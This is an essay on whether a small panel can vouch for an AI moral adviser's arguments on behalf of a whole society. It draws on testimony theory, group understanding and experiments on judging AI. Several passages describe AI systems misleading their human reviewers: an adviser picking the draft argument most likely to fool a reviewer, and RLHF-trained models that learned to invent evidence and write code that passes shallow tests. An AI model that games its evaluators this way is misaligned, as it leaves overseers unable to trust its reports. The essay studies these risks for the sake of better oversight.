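# When only a few people can follow an AI adviser's moral arguments: vouching, trust and what a society can verify

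## The proposal that a few should check moral advice for everyone

Every modern society depends on experts, and people take most of what they know about medicine, engineering or law on the word of somebody who has studied it. AI systems that give moral advice could lead people to do the same in ethics. If only a few people can follow an AI system's reasoning about what a society ought to do, those few could check it and tell everyone else whether it holds up. The proposal belongs to social epistemology, the study of how people acquire knowledge from one another, and also to democratic theory, because the advice would shape laws. A patient can often find out that a doctor was wrong, but it is much less clear how a society would find out that its moral advisers were wrong.

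Imagine a country of ten million people that asks an AI adviser whether public policy should favour more lives or better lives. Governments face versions of this question when they choose between paying for larger families and spending the same money on the health and schooling of existing people. The adviser recommends a policy and gives a long, unfamiliar argument for it. After two years of study, about 200 people can follow the argument. Five of them form a panel, which declares it sound. Journalists report the panel's verdict, and the citizens vote.

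The five panellists are intermediaries, meaning that they can follow the adviser's argument and report on it to people who cannot. The journalists only pass on a verdict they cannot check. One person in 50,000 can follow the argument, so most citizens will never have met anyone who can.

### Why moral advice has no answer key

A hospital can test a program for spotting tumours by running it on old scans and comparing its output with what surgeons later found. Early builders of moral advisers wanted a similar test. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, a program that learned from a medical ethicist. For each case, the ethicist rated the possible responses against four duties (respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice) and marked one response as right. The program needed a single definitive answer per case, so it could not learn from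 two ethicists who disagreed, and medical ethicists disagree about cases, principles and whole frameworks. Because the correct answers were one ethicist's opinions, a high score would have shown only that the program could predict those opinions.

Researchers still test AI systems in much this way. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on the moral competence of language models and found that 52 compared the models' judgments with a reference standard, ranging from crowd workers' opinions to those of experts. Only ten assessed whether a verdict fell within the range of reasonable answers. They object to this method because, where reasonable people disagree, there is often no single correct moral answer for a model to match.

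The country's problem arises even if that claim is too strong. It is enough that, as Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) claim in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, nobody has realistic access to the true answers in ethics and most of philosophy, and no method for settling the questions is widely accepted. There may be a right answer about how to weigh more lives against better lives, but the country has no way to look it up, and later events will not reveal it. If a policy that favours more lives works, there will be more lives, but that will not show whether this was the right aim.

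People can inspect the argument itself. Cooper and colleagues hold that philosophical arguments are easier to evaluate, and less contentious, than conclusions, which is partly why they collected 951 rated critiques. One item is a supposed derivation of an "ought" from an "is": Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline; all her beliefs are true; therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is mistaken, because the premise only states what somebody believes, and three raters gave the critique between 0 and 0.05 out of 1. Another critique is that the "ought" is hidden in the second premise. The same raters gave it 0.95 or more, and they did not need to share a moral theory to agree on these scores.

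Admittedly, the conditions favored agreement. A short item took five to fifteen minutes to rate, and most of the raters had created the dataset. Even so, their scores for the strength of a subtler critique, about approval voting, ranged from 0.55 to 0.94. Nobody has shown that raters would still agree about an argument that takes two years to learn.

Still, the result suggests a natural test of moral advice, which is whether the person who receives it can follow the argument and still find it sound. The test's great advantage is that she would not need to know whether the adviser was honest, biased or badly trained. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, say something similar about mathematical proofs, which mathematicians prize because a reader can in principle check every step alone, without relying on anyone's word. A citizen who checked the adviser's argument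 this way might also find a premise she rejects. This matters a good deal in ethics, where even a flawless deduction gives her little reason to accept the conclusion if she thinks a premise is false.

A person can be convinced by a fluent argument, and feel sure they understood it, but still fail the test because they can't say what would follow if one premise changed. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis (2026)* warns that good moral reasoning can be hard to distinguish from rhetoric that merely justifies a verdict, and cites evidence that the leading AI systems now out-persuade prepared expert debaters who have a stake in winning.

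In the example, 9,999,800 people cannot apply the test and have no verdict of their own on the argument. Teaching the argument to everybody would take twenty million person-years, assuming everybody could learn it, which is doubtful. The country could ignore the advice, adopt the policy on the adviser's say-so without checking it, or have the 200 apply the test while the rest rely on the result. The last option fits the philosopher John Hardwig's argument, made in the 1980s, that people must rely on experts for a large part of what they believe.

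### Knowing, understanding and taking someone's word

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* uses "testimony" for any occasion on which one person tells another something, in court or out. A belief rests on testimony when the hearer holds it because somebody said so. Such a belief can amount to knowledge, roughly when it is true and the hearer's grounds are good enough that she is not right by luck. Most people know their own date of birth only from testimony.

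Philosophers disagree about what a hearer needs before she may believe what she is told. On one view, which goes back to David Hume, she needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable. On another, which goes back to Thomas Reid, she may believe the speaker unless she has some reason for doubt. The disagreement is sharper when the claim is a moral one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* gives the example of a friend who says that a taco truck is open. Everyone agrees that the friend's word can justify believing this, but it is far less clear whether it could justify believing that eating the meat the truck sells is wrong.

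Moral deference is believing a moral claim because someone else says it, without seeing the reasons for it. A citizen who accepts the policy because the panel endorsed it is deferring. If the panel is right, and her grounds for trusting it are good, she may even know that the policy is right. But she lacks moral understanding, a grasp of why the claim is true. With that understanding, one of the 200 could do three things she could not: explain why the policy is right, answer an objection to it, and work out whether the same reasons would hold in a neighbouring country whose population was shrinking.

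Vouching connects the two groups. An intermediary vouches when she tells other people that an argument is sound so that they can rely on it without following it themselves. She invites them to act on her check instead of their own, which is more than reporting an opinion.

### Vouching for an argument and vouching for an adviser

A panellist who says "I followed the argument and it is sound" vouches for the argument. If she instead says "the AI is usually right", she vouches for the adviser. Newspaper readers could easily miss the difference, because she recommends accepting the policy either way.

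Vouching for an argument takes different evidence from vouching for the adviser. A panellist who vouches for an argument must have understood it, but she needs no opinion about the adviser, because a sound argument from an unreliable source is still sound. Her word covers only that argument, not the adviser's later advice. She can vouch for the adviser without having followed any of its arguments, but she needs evidence of its track record. With that evidence, her word extends to questions that nobody has yet asked.

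It is hard to see how an adviser could establish a track record in ethics. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Hume's sort of trust as an inference that a speaker is probably reliable now because that speaker, or others like them, have generally been reliable about such things. Hume thought people could draw this inference because they had so often seen reports match the facts, but nobody gets to check moral advice that way. The panellist could count how often the adviser agreed with respected ethicists, but that would rely on the same kind of answer key as MedEthEx, and it would count against the adviser whenever they disagreed because the ethicists had missed something.

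She could also keep a record of the arguments that she and her colleagues had followed and found sound. This is perhaps the best track record available, but it supports trusting arguments they cannot follow only on the assumption that the adviser reasons as well in those as in the ones people can check.

The adviser's own stated confidence would not fill the gap. According to Harvard's Ash Center, Sarah Hubbard, David Kidd and Andrei Stupu gave four leading AI models hard ethical trade-offs, and the models reported feeling conflicted but still made sweeping, decisive choices. If a model's stated doubt has so little effect on what it recommends, a panellist learns little from its stated confidence.

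### How much of this exists in December 2026

In mathematics, AI systems have already produced reasoning that specialists cannot follow. OpenAI released 372 papers of AI-written mathematics in October 2026, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, described human understanding of their ideas as still to come. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, made with the company's Claude model, of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Alpöge published no version in ordinary prose. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts the written-out argument at about 60,000 pages.

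Within a day, the people who maintain Lean and its library of mathematics declared full confidence in the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proves that exact statement, and several independently written checkers had accepted it. None of this required anyone to understand why the hypothesis is true, and almost nobody understands the proof, even though it is correct. Moral arguments cannot be verified in this way, because no program exists that checks whether their premises are true.

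Even so, a moral argument might contain long stretches of mathematics. Cooper and colleagues point out that the theory of how to combine people's preferences mixes two kinds of question. Proof can settle whether a set of axioms is consistent, but deciding whether a formula captures what people mean by "fair" takes judgment. An argument about more lives and better lives could easily mix the two as well, and this is probably the most realistic way for a moral argument to become too hard for most people to follow. A computer could check the theorems, but someone would still have to judge whether they were about the right thing.

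Studies of AI moral advice itself have used much easier material. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) asked 299 American adults to rate moral evaluations without knowing their source. The participants rated GPT-4's evaluations as more virtuous, trustworthy and intelligent than those of university students. Danica Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-4o's advice with that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. The 900 people they recruited online rated the model's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than his, according to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that casual raters might have trouble accepting an answer that Appiah had thought about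 for a long time.

Part of that complaint does not apply to a pilot study that another team had already run in September and October 2023. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) included 17 academics and clergy among their raters and gave GPT-4 a sample of Appiah's writing so that style would not decide the result. Across all raters, Appiah's advice and GPT-4's scored about equally for usefulness, and raters chose the model's in 57% of blind head-to-head comparisons. The experts chose it 55.5% of the time, but they made too few choices to distinguish this from an even split. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate the effect of good advice from that of smooth prose, and a 2025 reply to Aharoni's study is titled *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*. Belief about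 the source also matters. Participants in *A moral Turing test* agreed more with justifications they believed a human had written, whoever had actually written them, yet they leaned further towards the AI's judgments as the scenarios grew more complex.

Ratings are a poor measure of reasoning, and some researchers have tried to look at the reasoning directly. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, had models list what a good analysis of a moral dilemma should consider, and compared the lists with ones by professional philosophers. Three leading models captured 84 to 89% of the philosophers' points and added many of their own. But four small models captured 81 to 86%, which suggests that listing considerations is the easy part of moral reasoning. The models were also given ready-made dilemmas. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) argues that a tidy scenario makes the model's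 task much easier, because its writer has already picked out the facts that matter morally.

Ordinary readers in the rating studies could follow the advice, since they could hardly have rated it otherwise. Nobody has yet produced a sound and important moral argument that only a few hundred people can follow. Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, doubts that present models reason morally at all, because they cannot derive for themselves the principles they ought to follow. An intermediary could set that doubt aside, since an argument's soundness does not depend on what produced it, but the doubt is relevant to how soon such an argument might appear. The country's adviser therefore remains hypothetical, though the mathematics of 2026 makes it less far-fetched than it was a year or two ago.

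If such an argument did arrive, what could the five panellists establish by following it, and would their understanding count as the country's? What would the other citizens gain from the panel's testimony, and how could they tell whether to trust it? How reliable would that testimony remain after journalists and certifiers passed it on, and how much more reliable would it be with more panellists? If all of that went well, would the country be entitled to act on reasons that nearly all of its citizens cannot follow?

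## What an intermediary who follows the argument can check

Following an argument sounds like a single activity, but it draws on several abilities, and each can catch errors that the others let through. The philosopher Alison Hills has drawn up a list of them. On her account, a person understands why something is so when she has a certain control over the claim and the reasons for it. *Group Understanding*, a paper on whether groups as well as individuals can understand things, sets out what that control consists of. Call the claim p and the reason for it q. Someone who understands why p can do some or all of the following:

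1. follow another person's explanation of why p;
2. explain why p in her own words;
3. infer p from q;
4. infer a similar claim from similar reasons;
5. start from p and give q as the right explanation;
6. start from a similar claim and give the right explanation of that.

In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) does not object to moral advice that the recipient critically assesses. The six abilities are a fair description of what that assessment would involve.

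### Trying the abilities on a short argument

The argument in the example takes two years to learn, but a fragment is enough to test the abilities. The fragment used here is based on a puzzle in Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) and compares three populations on a scale of wellbeing where any life above zero is worth living.

| Population | Who lives in it | Total wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
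| A | 10 million people at level 10 | 100 million |
| A+ | The same 10 million at level 10, and 10 million more at level 4 | 140 million |
| B | 20 million people at level 8 | 160 million |

Suppose the adviser argues that A+ is not worse than A, because it only adds people whose lives are worth living and takes nothing from anyone else. The adviser then argues that B is better than A+, because it contains more wellbeing, distributed equally. The adviser concludes that B is better than A, and that the country should therefore prefer more people who are each somewhat worse off.

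A panellist who follows this argument step by step can find a mistake. Some pairs of outcomes may be impossible to rank, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. If A and A+ are such a pair, both premises can be true while B is no better than A. It follows only that B is not worse than A, because if A were better than B, it would also be better than A+, which the first premise rules out. The adviser can fix this step by claiming instead that A+ is at least as good as A. The argument is then valid, but following it again will not reveal whether its premises are true.

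If the intermediary put the argument in her own words, she would notice a term that changes its meaning partway through. For example, "worth living" in the first premise might mean that people are glad to be alive, while the levels in the second premise measure health and schooling. She would then find that no single paraphrase fits both. Paraphrasing also removes the adviser's prose, which is useful because Meincke and colleagues found it hard to separate good advice from smooth writing. But it does not expose a false claim that is clearly stated.

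She could also put the adviser's text away and try to reach the conclusion from the premises alone, which tends to expose unstated assumptions. Here she would need to assume that "better than" carries over from one comparison to the next, so that if B is better than A+, and A+ is at least as good as A, then B is better than A. Most people would grant this, but the philosopher Larry Temkin has argued against it at length. This exercise cannot reveal considerations the adviser left out. For example, the fragment does not mention the parents who would raise ten million more children, and its conclusion follows without them.

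A panellist can also test the premises themselves on similar cases. If the reasoning supports moving the country from A to B, it should also support adding 20 million people to B at level 3.2 and then levelling everyone out at 6.4. After ten such rounds there are about 10 billion people at level 1.1, and by the same reasoning this is better than 10 million people at level 10. Parfit called a result of this kind the Repugnant Conclusion. A panellist who rejects it has learned that one of the premises or assumptions is false, but not which one. Some philosophers accept the conclusion and think the intuition against it is mistaken.

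This ability fails when a false premise gives results that seem acceptable in every case the panellist thinks of. A lawyer in eighteenth-century England who wondered whether a husband should control his wife's property could have tested the principle against dozens of marriages and found the results acceptable in all of them, because his sense of what was acceptable came from the same society as the principle.

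Hills's two remaining abilities involve starting with a claim and finding the reasons for it. Suppose the policy of favouring more lives is right, but only because a shrinking workforce cannot pay for pensions. A panellist who can explain the policy correctly will notice that the premise about extra lives does not help justify it, and that the case for the policy would disappear if the pension problem did. Or suppose the adviser tells a crowded neighbouring country to favour better lives instead. The panellist can look for a reason for the difference, and if she finds none, the adviser has probably made an arbitrary exception. In both cases, though, she can only choose among explanations she has thought of.

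A panellist could manage all six exercises and still be wrong. *Group Understanding* assumes, like most of the literature, that nobody can understand why a claim is true unless it is true. If the policy is wrong, her fluent explanations of why it is right are not understanding, although they would feel the same to her. She can show other people that she has done the exercises, but whether she understands depends partly on whether the policy is right, which is what everyone wanted to find out.

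Experts can have some of these abilities without the others. An OpenAI model produced a proof in quantum information theory that began where one of Henry Yuen's papers had left off. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen guessed that he might be able to check the calculations in an afternoon. He would still not know why the approach made sense, or what else the same techniques could prove. Checking the calculations is enough to show that a theorem is true, but a moral argument needs more, because people test a moral premise largely by what it implies in other cases, and a panellist in Yuen's position could not yet say much about those.

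Some philosophers think Hills's list is too short. In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, Paulina Sliwa objects that it cannot account for the importance of first-hand experience. A panellist who has never been poor might complete every exercise correctly and still have little idea what a life at level 4 is like. *The Object of Moral Understanding* (Dishaw 2024) questions an assumption shared by most of the recent literature, that moral understanding is a kind of understanding why. If either is right, passing Hills's tests shows less than it seems to, at least for arguments whose premises describe what a certain kind of life is like.

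### What one reviewer's endorsement is worth

Even a good reviewer makes mistakes, so her endorsement is evidence rather than proof. Suppose she reviews 200 arguments, half of them sound, and endorses 90% of the sound ones and 20% of the unsound ones. She then endorses 90 sound arguments and 20 unsound ones, so an endorsed argument has an 82% chance (90 out of 110) of being sound.

The likelihood ratio gives the same result. This ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false, in this case 90% divided by 20%, or 4.5. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds, so even odds become 4.5 to 1. The result depends heavily on the prior. If only one argument in ten were sound to begin with, the same endorsement would raise the probability to 33%.

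These numbers apply only if nobody chose the arguments with the reviewer in mind. An adviser could draft several arguments for the same conclusion, predict which one she would find most convincing, and show her only that one. If each unsound draft has an independent 20% chance of getting past her, at least one of five drafts would get past her 67% of the time, and at least one of six 74% of the time. So an adviser that predicts her well needs only five or six drafts to raise the chance that an unsound argument gets past her from 20% to about 70%.

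At 70%, the likelihood ratio falls to 1.3, and the probability that an endorsed argument is sound falls from 82% to 56%. (Choosing among drafts would help sound arguments too, but they have less room to improve. With five drafts of each kind, the probability would be about 60%.) The reviewer is just as careful and would feel as sure as before.

Her rejections remain more reliable than her approvals. Without selection, an argument she rejects has an 11% chance of being sound. If the second figure is 70%, she rejects 10 sound arguments and 30 unsound ones, so the chance rises only to 25%. Citizens facing a persuasive adviser can therefore expect to learn more from a panellist's objection than from her approval.

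Because the panellist sometimes makes mistakes, the value of her endorsement depends on how the adviser came to give her the argument. Vouching for an argument therefore doesn't fully spare her from having to judge the adviser, as it first appeared to.

In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* (2018), Wei Dai, who has long written about AI and philosophy, gave a reason to expect that AI systems will be selected for persuasiveness. Changing what people value has a clear objective, so a developer can easily find data to train an AI system to do it. Protecting people against manipulation requires telling it apart from helpful moral argument, and nobody has a comparable training signal for that. A system that learns from human reactions may therefore become persuasive about ethics long before it becomes right, and its readers may not be able to tell.

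The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He grants that conceptual work is harder to evaluate than experiments, but he distinguishes evaluating a piece of work from evaluating the process that produced it, and thinks progress on research that is easier to check could improve both kinds of evaluation. For the panel, evaluating the process would mean finding out how the adviser's developers trained it and whether it tailors its arguments to its readers. This evidence could show whether the reviewer's error rate is nearer 20% or 70%, though not whether a moral argument is sound. In the calculation above, the reviewer's endorsement is useful at 20% and nearly worthless at 70%.

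### Experiments on judging systems that know more

Nobody has measured these error rates for moral arguments, because that would require a set of arguments already known to be sound or unsound. Researchers have measured something similar on questions with known answers by giving an AI system information that its human judges lack.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues tested human judges on questions about short stories, each with one right and one wrong answer. Two language models that could read the story argued for opposite answers, and a judge who could not read it chose one. The judges could see which of the models' quotations came from the story. They were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they answered without any help.

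Having an opponent seems to help judges reach the right answer. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), an earlier study of the same kind by Julian Michael and colleagues, used human debaters and compared debate with a single expert arguing for one answer, which might be wrong. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after hearing the single expert. The panel in the example has the weaker arrangement, with one adviser and no opponent. Hills's exercises most often miss considerations that the adviser left out. A second AI system assigned to attack the argument could supply them, since an opponent has good reason to bring them up.

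Training can also make an AI's errors harder for a judge to spot. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained models to earn human approval on story questions and programming problems. People then had between three and ten minutes to decide whether an answer was right. After training, the answers were more convincing but no more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the story questions and 18 on the programming problems. Without being asked to mislead anyone, the models had learned to pick out or invent supporting evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests people were likely to try.

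With a rise of 24 points, the reviewer in the calculation would endorse 44% of unsound arguments instead of 20%, and the probability that an endorsed argument is sound would fall from 82% to 67%. A panellist with two years would surely do better than a volunteer with ten minutes, but her adviser would be far more capable than a model from 2024, and she would have no story to look things up in afterwards.

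In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Salman Rahman and colleagues moved closer to ethics by using judges who already had strong opinions. People with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 assessed factual claims about it after hearing either two AI advisers on opposite sides or one adviser alone. Debate made their judgments more accurate than the single adviser did, with a gain that reached 15% among people with mainstream views but only about 5% among sceptics. A debate over population policy would meet the same difficulty, since the panellists would arrive with moral convictions and nobody could say which of them started out mistaken.

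Reviewers also reject correct work, as a 2026 test of AI in theoretical physics showed. According to Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, physicists contributed 50 unpublished problems they had already solved. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave the contributors' answer to nearly 90% of them. The organisers then showed the model the human solutions and asked where it had gone wrong. The model attributed the disagreements to mistakes in the human solutions, and it proved to be right in all but one case, which brought its score to 49 out of 50.

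The experts had missed these errors but could confirm them once the model pointed to the place. This is encouraging for a panel because it suggests that people can check a specific objection they would not have found themselves. It also weakens the case for trusting people's rejections, since nearly every rejection in this test turned out to be the humans' mistake. The physicists could settle each dispute by redoing a calculation, which would not be possible if a panellist and an adviser disagreed over whether 10 billion people at level 1.1 are better than 10 million at level 10.

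A correct argument may also be hard to follow because the system explains it badly. In October 2026, the First Proof (2026) project brought in 30 experts for two days to grade AI solutions to ten research problems in mathematics, each with a known solution of at most 12 pages. The best system solved nine, yet a third of its answers received negative average scores for exposition. A panellist who gives up on a badly written argument has learned little about whether its conclusion is correct.

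### When reasons work as pressure

In all these experiments, the judges were trying to find the right answer. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, studied how people respond when they hear a moral verdict and have to answer straight after it. They adapted Solomon Asch's studies of conformity, in which people go along with a group that is plainly wrong. They randomly assigned 165 people to a control group or to one of three kinds of influence. Everyone answered 18 "trolley problem" dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one life to save several.

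In one group, each participant joined a video call with six actors who all gave the same scripted answer. In the other two groups, participants believed they were hearing an autonomous AI system, but a member of the research team was playing recordings in a synthetic voice. The recordings for one of these groups contained only a choice, while those for the other also included a sentence or two of justification, for example that an option would preserve more lives. On 12 of the 18 dilemmas, the scripted answers went against the prevailing moral view.

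| Source of the verdict | Average score (lower means more conformity) |
|---|---|
| Six people who agreed with each other | 1.12 |
| "AI" voice with a brief justification | 1.23 |
| "AI" voice with no justification | 1.56 |

Adding a justification made a large difference (0.8 standard deviations) and brought the voice's influence close to that of six unanimous people. This doesn't show that the participants were irrational, since some may have thought the justifications were good, and people ought to respond to good reasons. But a sentence naming a moral principle gave them very little to check. The experiment also had no group that heard plainly bad reasons, so we can't tell whether participants responded to the quality of the reasons or only to being given some.

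The panellists would hear the adviser's reasons for two years. A sensible precaution would be for each to write down, before reading any of the argument, what she thinks the right policy is and what would change her mind. She could then at least see how far her view had shifted, and try to say which step had shifted it.

### Two expert reviews from November 2026

Two small groups of experts spent November 2026 doing something close to what the panel would do. Each studied an AI company's results, which few people could assess, and reported on them to everyone else.

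The more famous result was OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The proof came both as 1,147 pages of prose and as Lean code. A committee of five, chaired by the physicist David Gross, reviewed it. Lausson (2026) reported early in the month, in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*, that the committee planned to release the Lean version first and the prose later.

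Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, explain that the computer settled whether the formal proof was valid. The hard question for the committee was whether the theorem it proved was the one OpenAI had announced. In a statement on November 3, they had said they were checking that the definitions in the code matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics. They found that OpenAI's formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to show that the theory was really Yang–Mills theory, and they wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. They also found that the submission did not properly credit the earlier work it rested on, a fault Lean cannot detect.

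Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, gives a two-line example of how a formal statement can differ from the theorem it is meant to express. Fermat's Last Theorem concerns positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include zero. Anyone who forgets this will write a statement that looks like the theorem but is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The code will still compile. The post also notes that, of the 290 OpenAI theorems released with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" beside the paper could easily have assumed so.

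On November 16, Anthropic gave several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, a set of results about lattices. Much of the encryption meant to withstand quantum computers is based on these mathematical structures. The most striking result was a quantum method for attacking certain lattice problems. As the problems get larger, the computation it requires grows much more slowly than that of earlier attacks.

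The cryptographers had to judge what this meant for systems in use. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that, against the current US standards, the new attack needs far more computation than the best known attacks. Even against the smallest versions, it would need far more than 2 to the power of 1,000 quantum operations. The attack gains an advantage only as each structured component grows, but the standards keep that size fixed and increase security by adding components. The group still expects the attack to improve soon, and it advises organisations to continue moving to the new standards, choose the highest security level they can support, and combine methods that rest on different mathematics.

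That advice depends on estimates of how much computation an attack would need, a forecast about future research, and the risk of staying with older systems that a quantum computer could break far more easily. No theorem implies it. But the cryptographers could calculate what an attack would require, with help from AI models, and anyone who doubts their conclusion can try to find an attack that needs less computation.

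Some of this could work for moral arguments too. A computer could check the fragment about A, A+ and B. It would have caught the slip from "not worse" to "better" immediately, leaving the panellists more time for everything else.

But moral argument has no standard definitions like those the Yang–Mills committee compared the code with. Philosophers disagree about what makes a life go well, and an argument about more lives and better lives may be partly an argument for one definition over another. A panellist who found that the adviser's formal definition of "wellbeing" differed from the usual meaning would have to decide whether this was an error or an improvement. Moral philosophers also lack a set of axioms that nearly everyone accepts. Most disagreement in ethics is about starting points, which mathematicians rarely need to argue about when they read a proof.

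Ethics also lacks the cryptographers' way of testing by attack. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026), in a joint statement on cryptography, describe the usual practice: "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them." Someone who breaks a cipher can read the message, so the cipher's designers have to admit that the attack succeeded. Philosophers often attack moral principles too, but a defender can accept the unwelcome result, as some do with the Repugnant Conclusion, and the two sides may never agree on whether the principle has been broken. Even in cryptography, surviving attacks is imperfect evidence that a system is secure. The companies report in the same statement that their models had found weaknesses in encryption that protects the internet today, and that these had been there all along.

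The panel could report its work as the Yang–Mills committee did. When Douglas and colleagues released the rest of OpenAI's material on November 25, they marked each item as unassessed and listed the problems they already knew of. A panellist reporting on the fragment could likewise write that the repaired argument is valid, that it depends on "better than" carrying over from one comparison to the next, and that ten rounds of it lead to 10 billion people at level 1.1. Any of the 200 could confirm those three statements. She might then add that she finds this result acceptable and therefore considers the argument sound. That is her own moral judgment, and another panellist who had checked the same steps as carefully could refuse to sign it.

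## Whether a society understands when only some of its members do

When the five panellists understand the adviser's argument, the country has checked the advice for itself only if their understanding counts as the country's. Otherwise, it has only their report that they checked it.

People talk as if groups could understand things. Kenneth Boyd's *Group Understanding* collects examples, from an advertisement for sunglasses to a news report about a working group at the US National Institutes of Health. Boyd also points out that laboratories explain why a drug works and apply the explanation to related problems, sometimes when no member could have done so alone. He thinks this is reason enough to ask what a group's understanding would consist of, though he doesn't take it as proof that groups literally understand anything.

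### Counting the people who understand

On what Boyd calls the deflationary account, a group understands why something is so if all or most of its members do. The country fails this test because only 200 of its people can follow the argument, and it would need more than five million.

Boyd argues that even this might not be enough. He imagines two historians, Celine and Tamika, who disagree about why Rome fell. Celine blames invading tribes and Tamika blames corrupt government. In the story, either cause alone would have brought the empire down, so each historian is partly right and has some understanding of why it fell. But anyone who asked the pair for an explanation would get two different ones, with different lessons for other empires. Boyd concludes that the pair does not understand why Rome fell, although each historian does to some degree. He calls this the problem of different bases.

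The country could have the same problem. Suppose all ten million citizens studied the question for two years. Half came to support the policy because extra worthwhile lives make the world better, and half because a shrinking workforce cannot pay for pensions. If both reasons are good, every citizen understands to some degree why the policy is right. But if a neighbouring country with secure pensions asked whether it should adopt the policy too, the first half would say yes and the second half would see no reason to.

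Counting is also awkward when the full explanation has two parts. Suppose the policy is right because of the extra lives and the pensions together, and three panellists vote. One accepts only the point about lives, one accepts only the point about pensions, and one accepts both. If they vote on each reason separately, both reasons pass two to one, but if they vote on the full explanation, it fails two to one. Boyd adapts this puzzle from the philosopher Philip Pettit. He does not claim that it is insoluble, but anyone who wants to count the people who understand has to say which vote matters.

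### When members rely on one another

Boyd prefers an inflationary account, on which a group's understanding does not depend solely on whether its members understand. A group could then understand something that none of its members did. But understanding involves grasping how the reasons support the claim, and it is hard to see how a group could grasp something that none of its members grasp. Boyd calls this the problem of distributed grasping.

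Boyd starts from literal grasping. A man falls into a river, and a friend throws him a rope. The current is too strong for the friend, so three more people take hold, and they pull him out. The four had a grip on the rope that none of them could have kept alone. By analogy, Boyd says, a group grasps a claim when the claim and its reasons are represented somewhere in the group and the members are mutually reliant. That is, they recognise that they are working towards the same understanding and that they could not reach it alone.

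Two car repair shops illustrate the idea. Both employ equally good specialists in brakes, engines and alignment. At Dependable Autobody, each mechanic does her part, knows what the others can do, and counts on them to do it. At Dysfunctional Autobody, the mechanics hardly speak, distrust each other and keep redoing each other's work. Both shops repair their cars. But suppose faults in a car's brakes and alignment combine to cause an odd noise. Boyd says that only Dependable understands, because its mechanics can combine their findings and tell the owner what caused the noise. Dysfunctional's mechanics might stop the noise without anyone being able to say why it started.

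The reliance has to be mutual. In another version of the river story, the friend who throws the rope is a bodybuilder who could manage alone, and the others take hold only to look helpful. The grip is his and not the group's, because they rely on him without his relying on them.

The country is in much the same position. Its citizens rely on the panellists to understand the argument, but the panellists could understand it just as well if nobody else paid attention. So on Boyd's account the country does not understand the argument, even though a group can count as understanding something on that account when most of its members don't.

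Citizens might make the reliance mutual by supplying something the panel needs. Suppose the argument depends on a premise about what life at level 4 is like, and none of the panellists has ever been poor, so they interview 3,000 people who have. The panel could not have established the premise without them, and if the interviewees know what their answers are for, both of Boyd's conditions seem to hold. Objections could work in the same way. Suppose a parent writes in to say that the fragment about A, A+ and B ignores the people who would raise the extra children. The panel needed her if none of its members had thought of this, but if they had already dealt with the point, she took part without contributing to the result.

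However, Boyd distinguishes a group that understands something from a group that only helps somebody else understand it, as when one person consults several scientists and puts together an explanation that none of them had. In the repair shop, no single mechanic understands the whole car, so if anyone understands it, the shop does. But each panellist can follow the entire argument once the interviews are finished, so the interviewees look more like the consulted scientists than like the mechanics.

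The one exception is if some of what the interviewees know about poverty comes only with experience and they cannot pass it on in an interview. Then no panellist fully understands the premise, and the understanding might belong to the panel and the interviewees together. It would still not belong to the country. On Boyd's account, members of a large group can rely on each other through smaller teams, as in a big laboratory, so a citizen would not need to deal with the panel directly. But she would have to belong to a team whose work the panel needed. With 3,000 interviewees and a few hundred useful letters, more than 9.99 million people would have contributed nothing.

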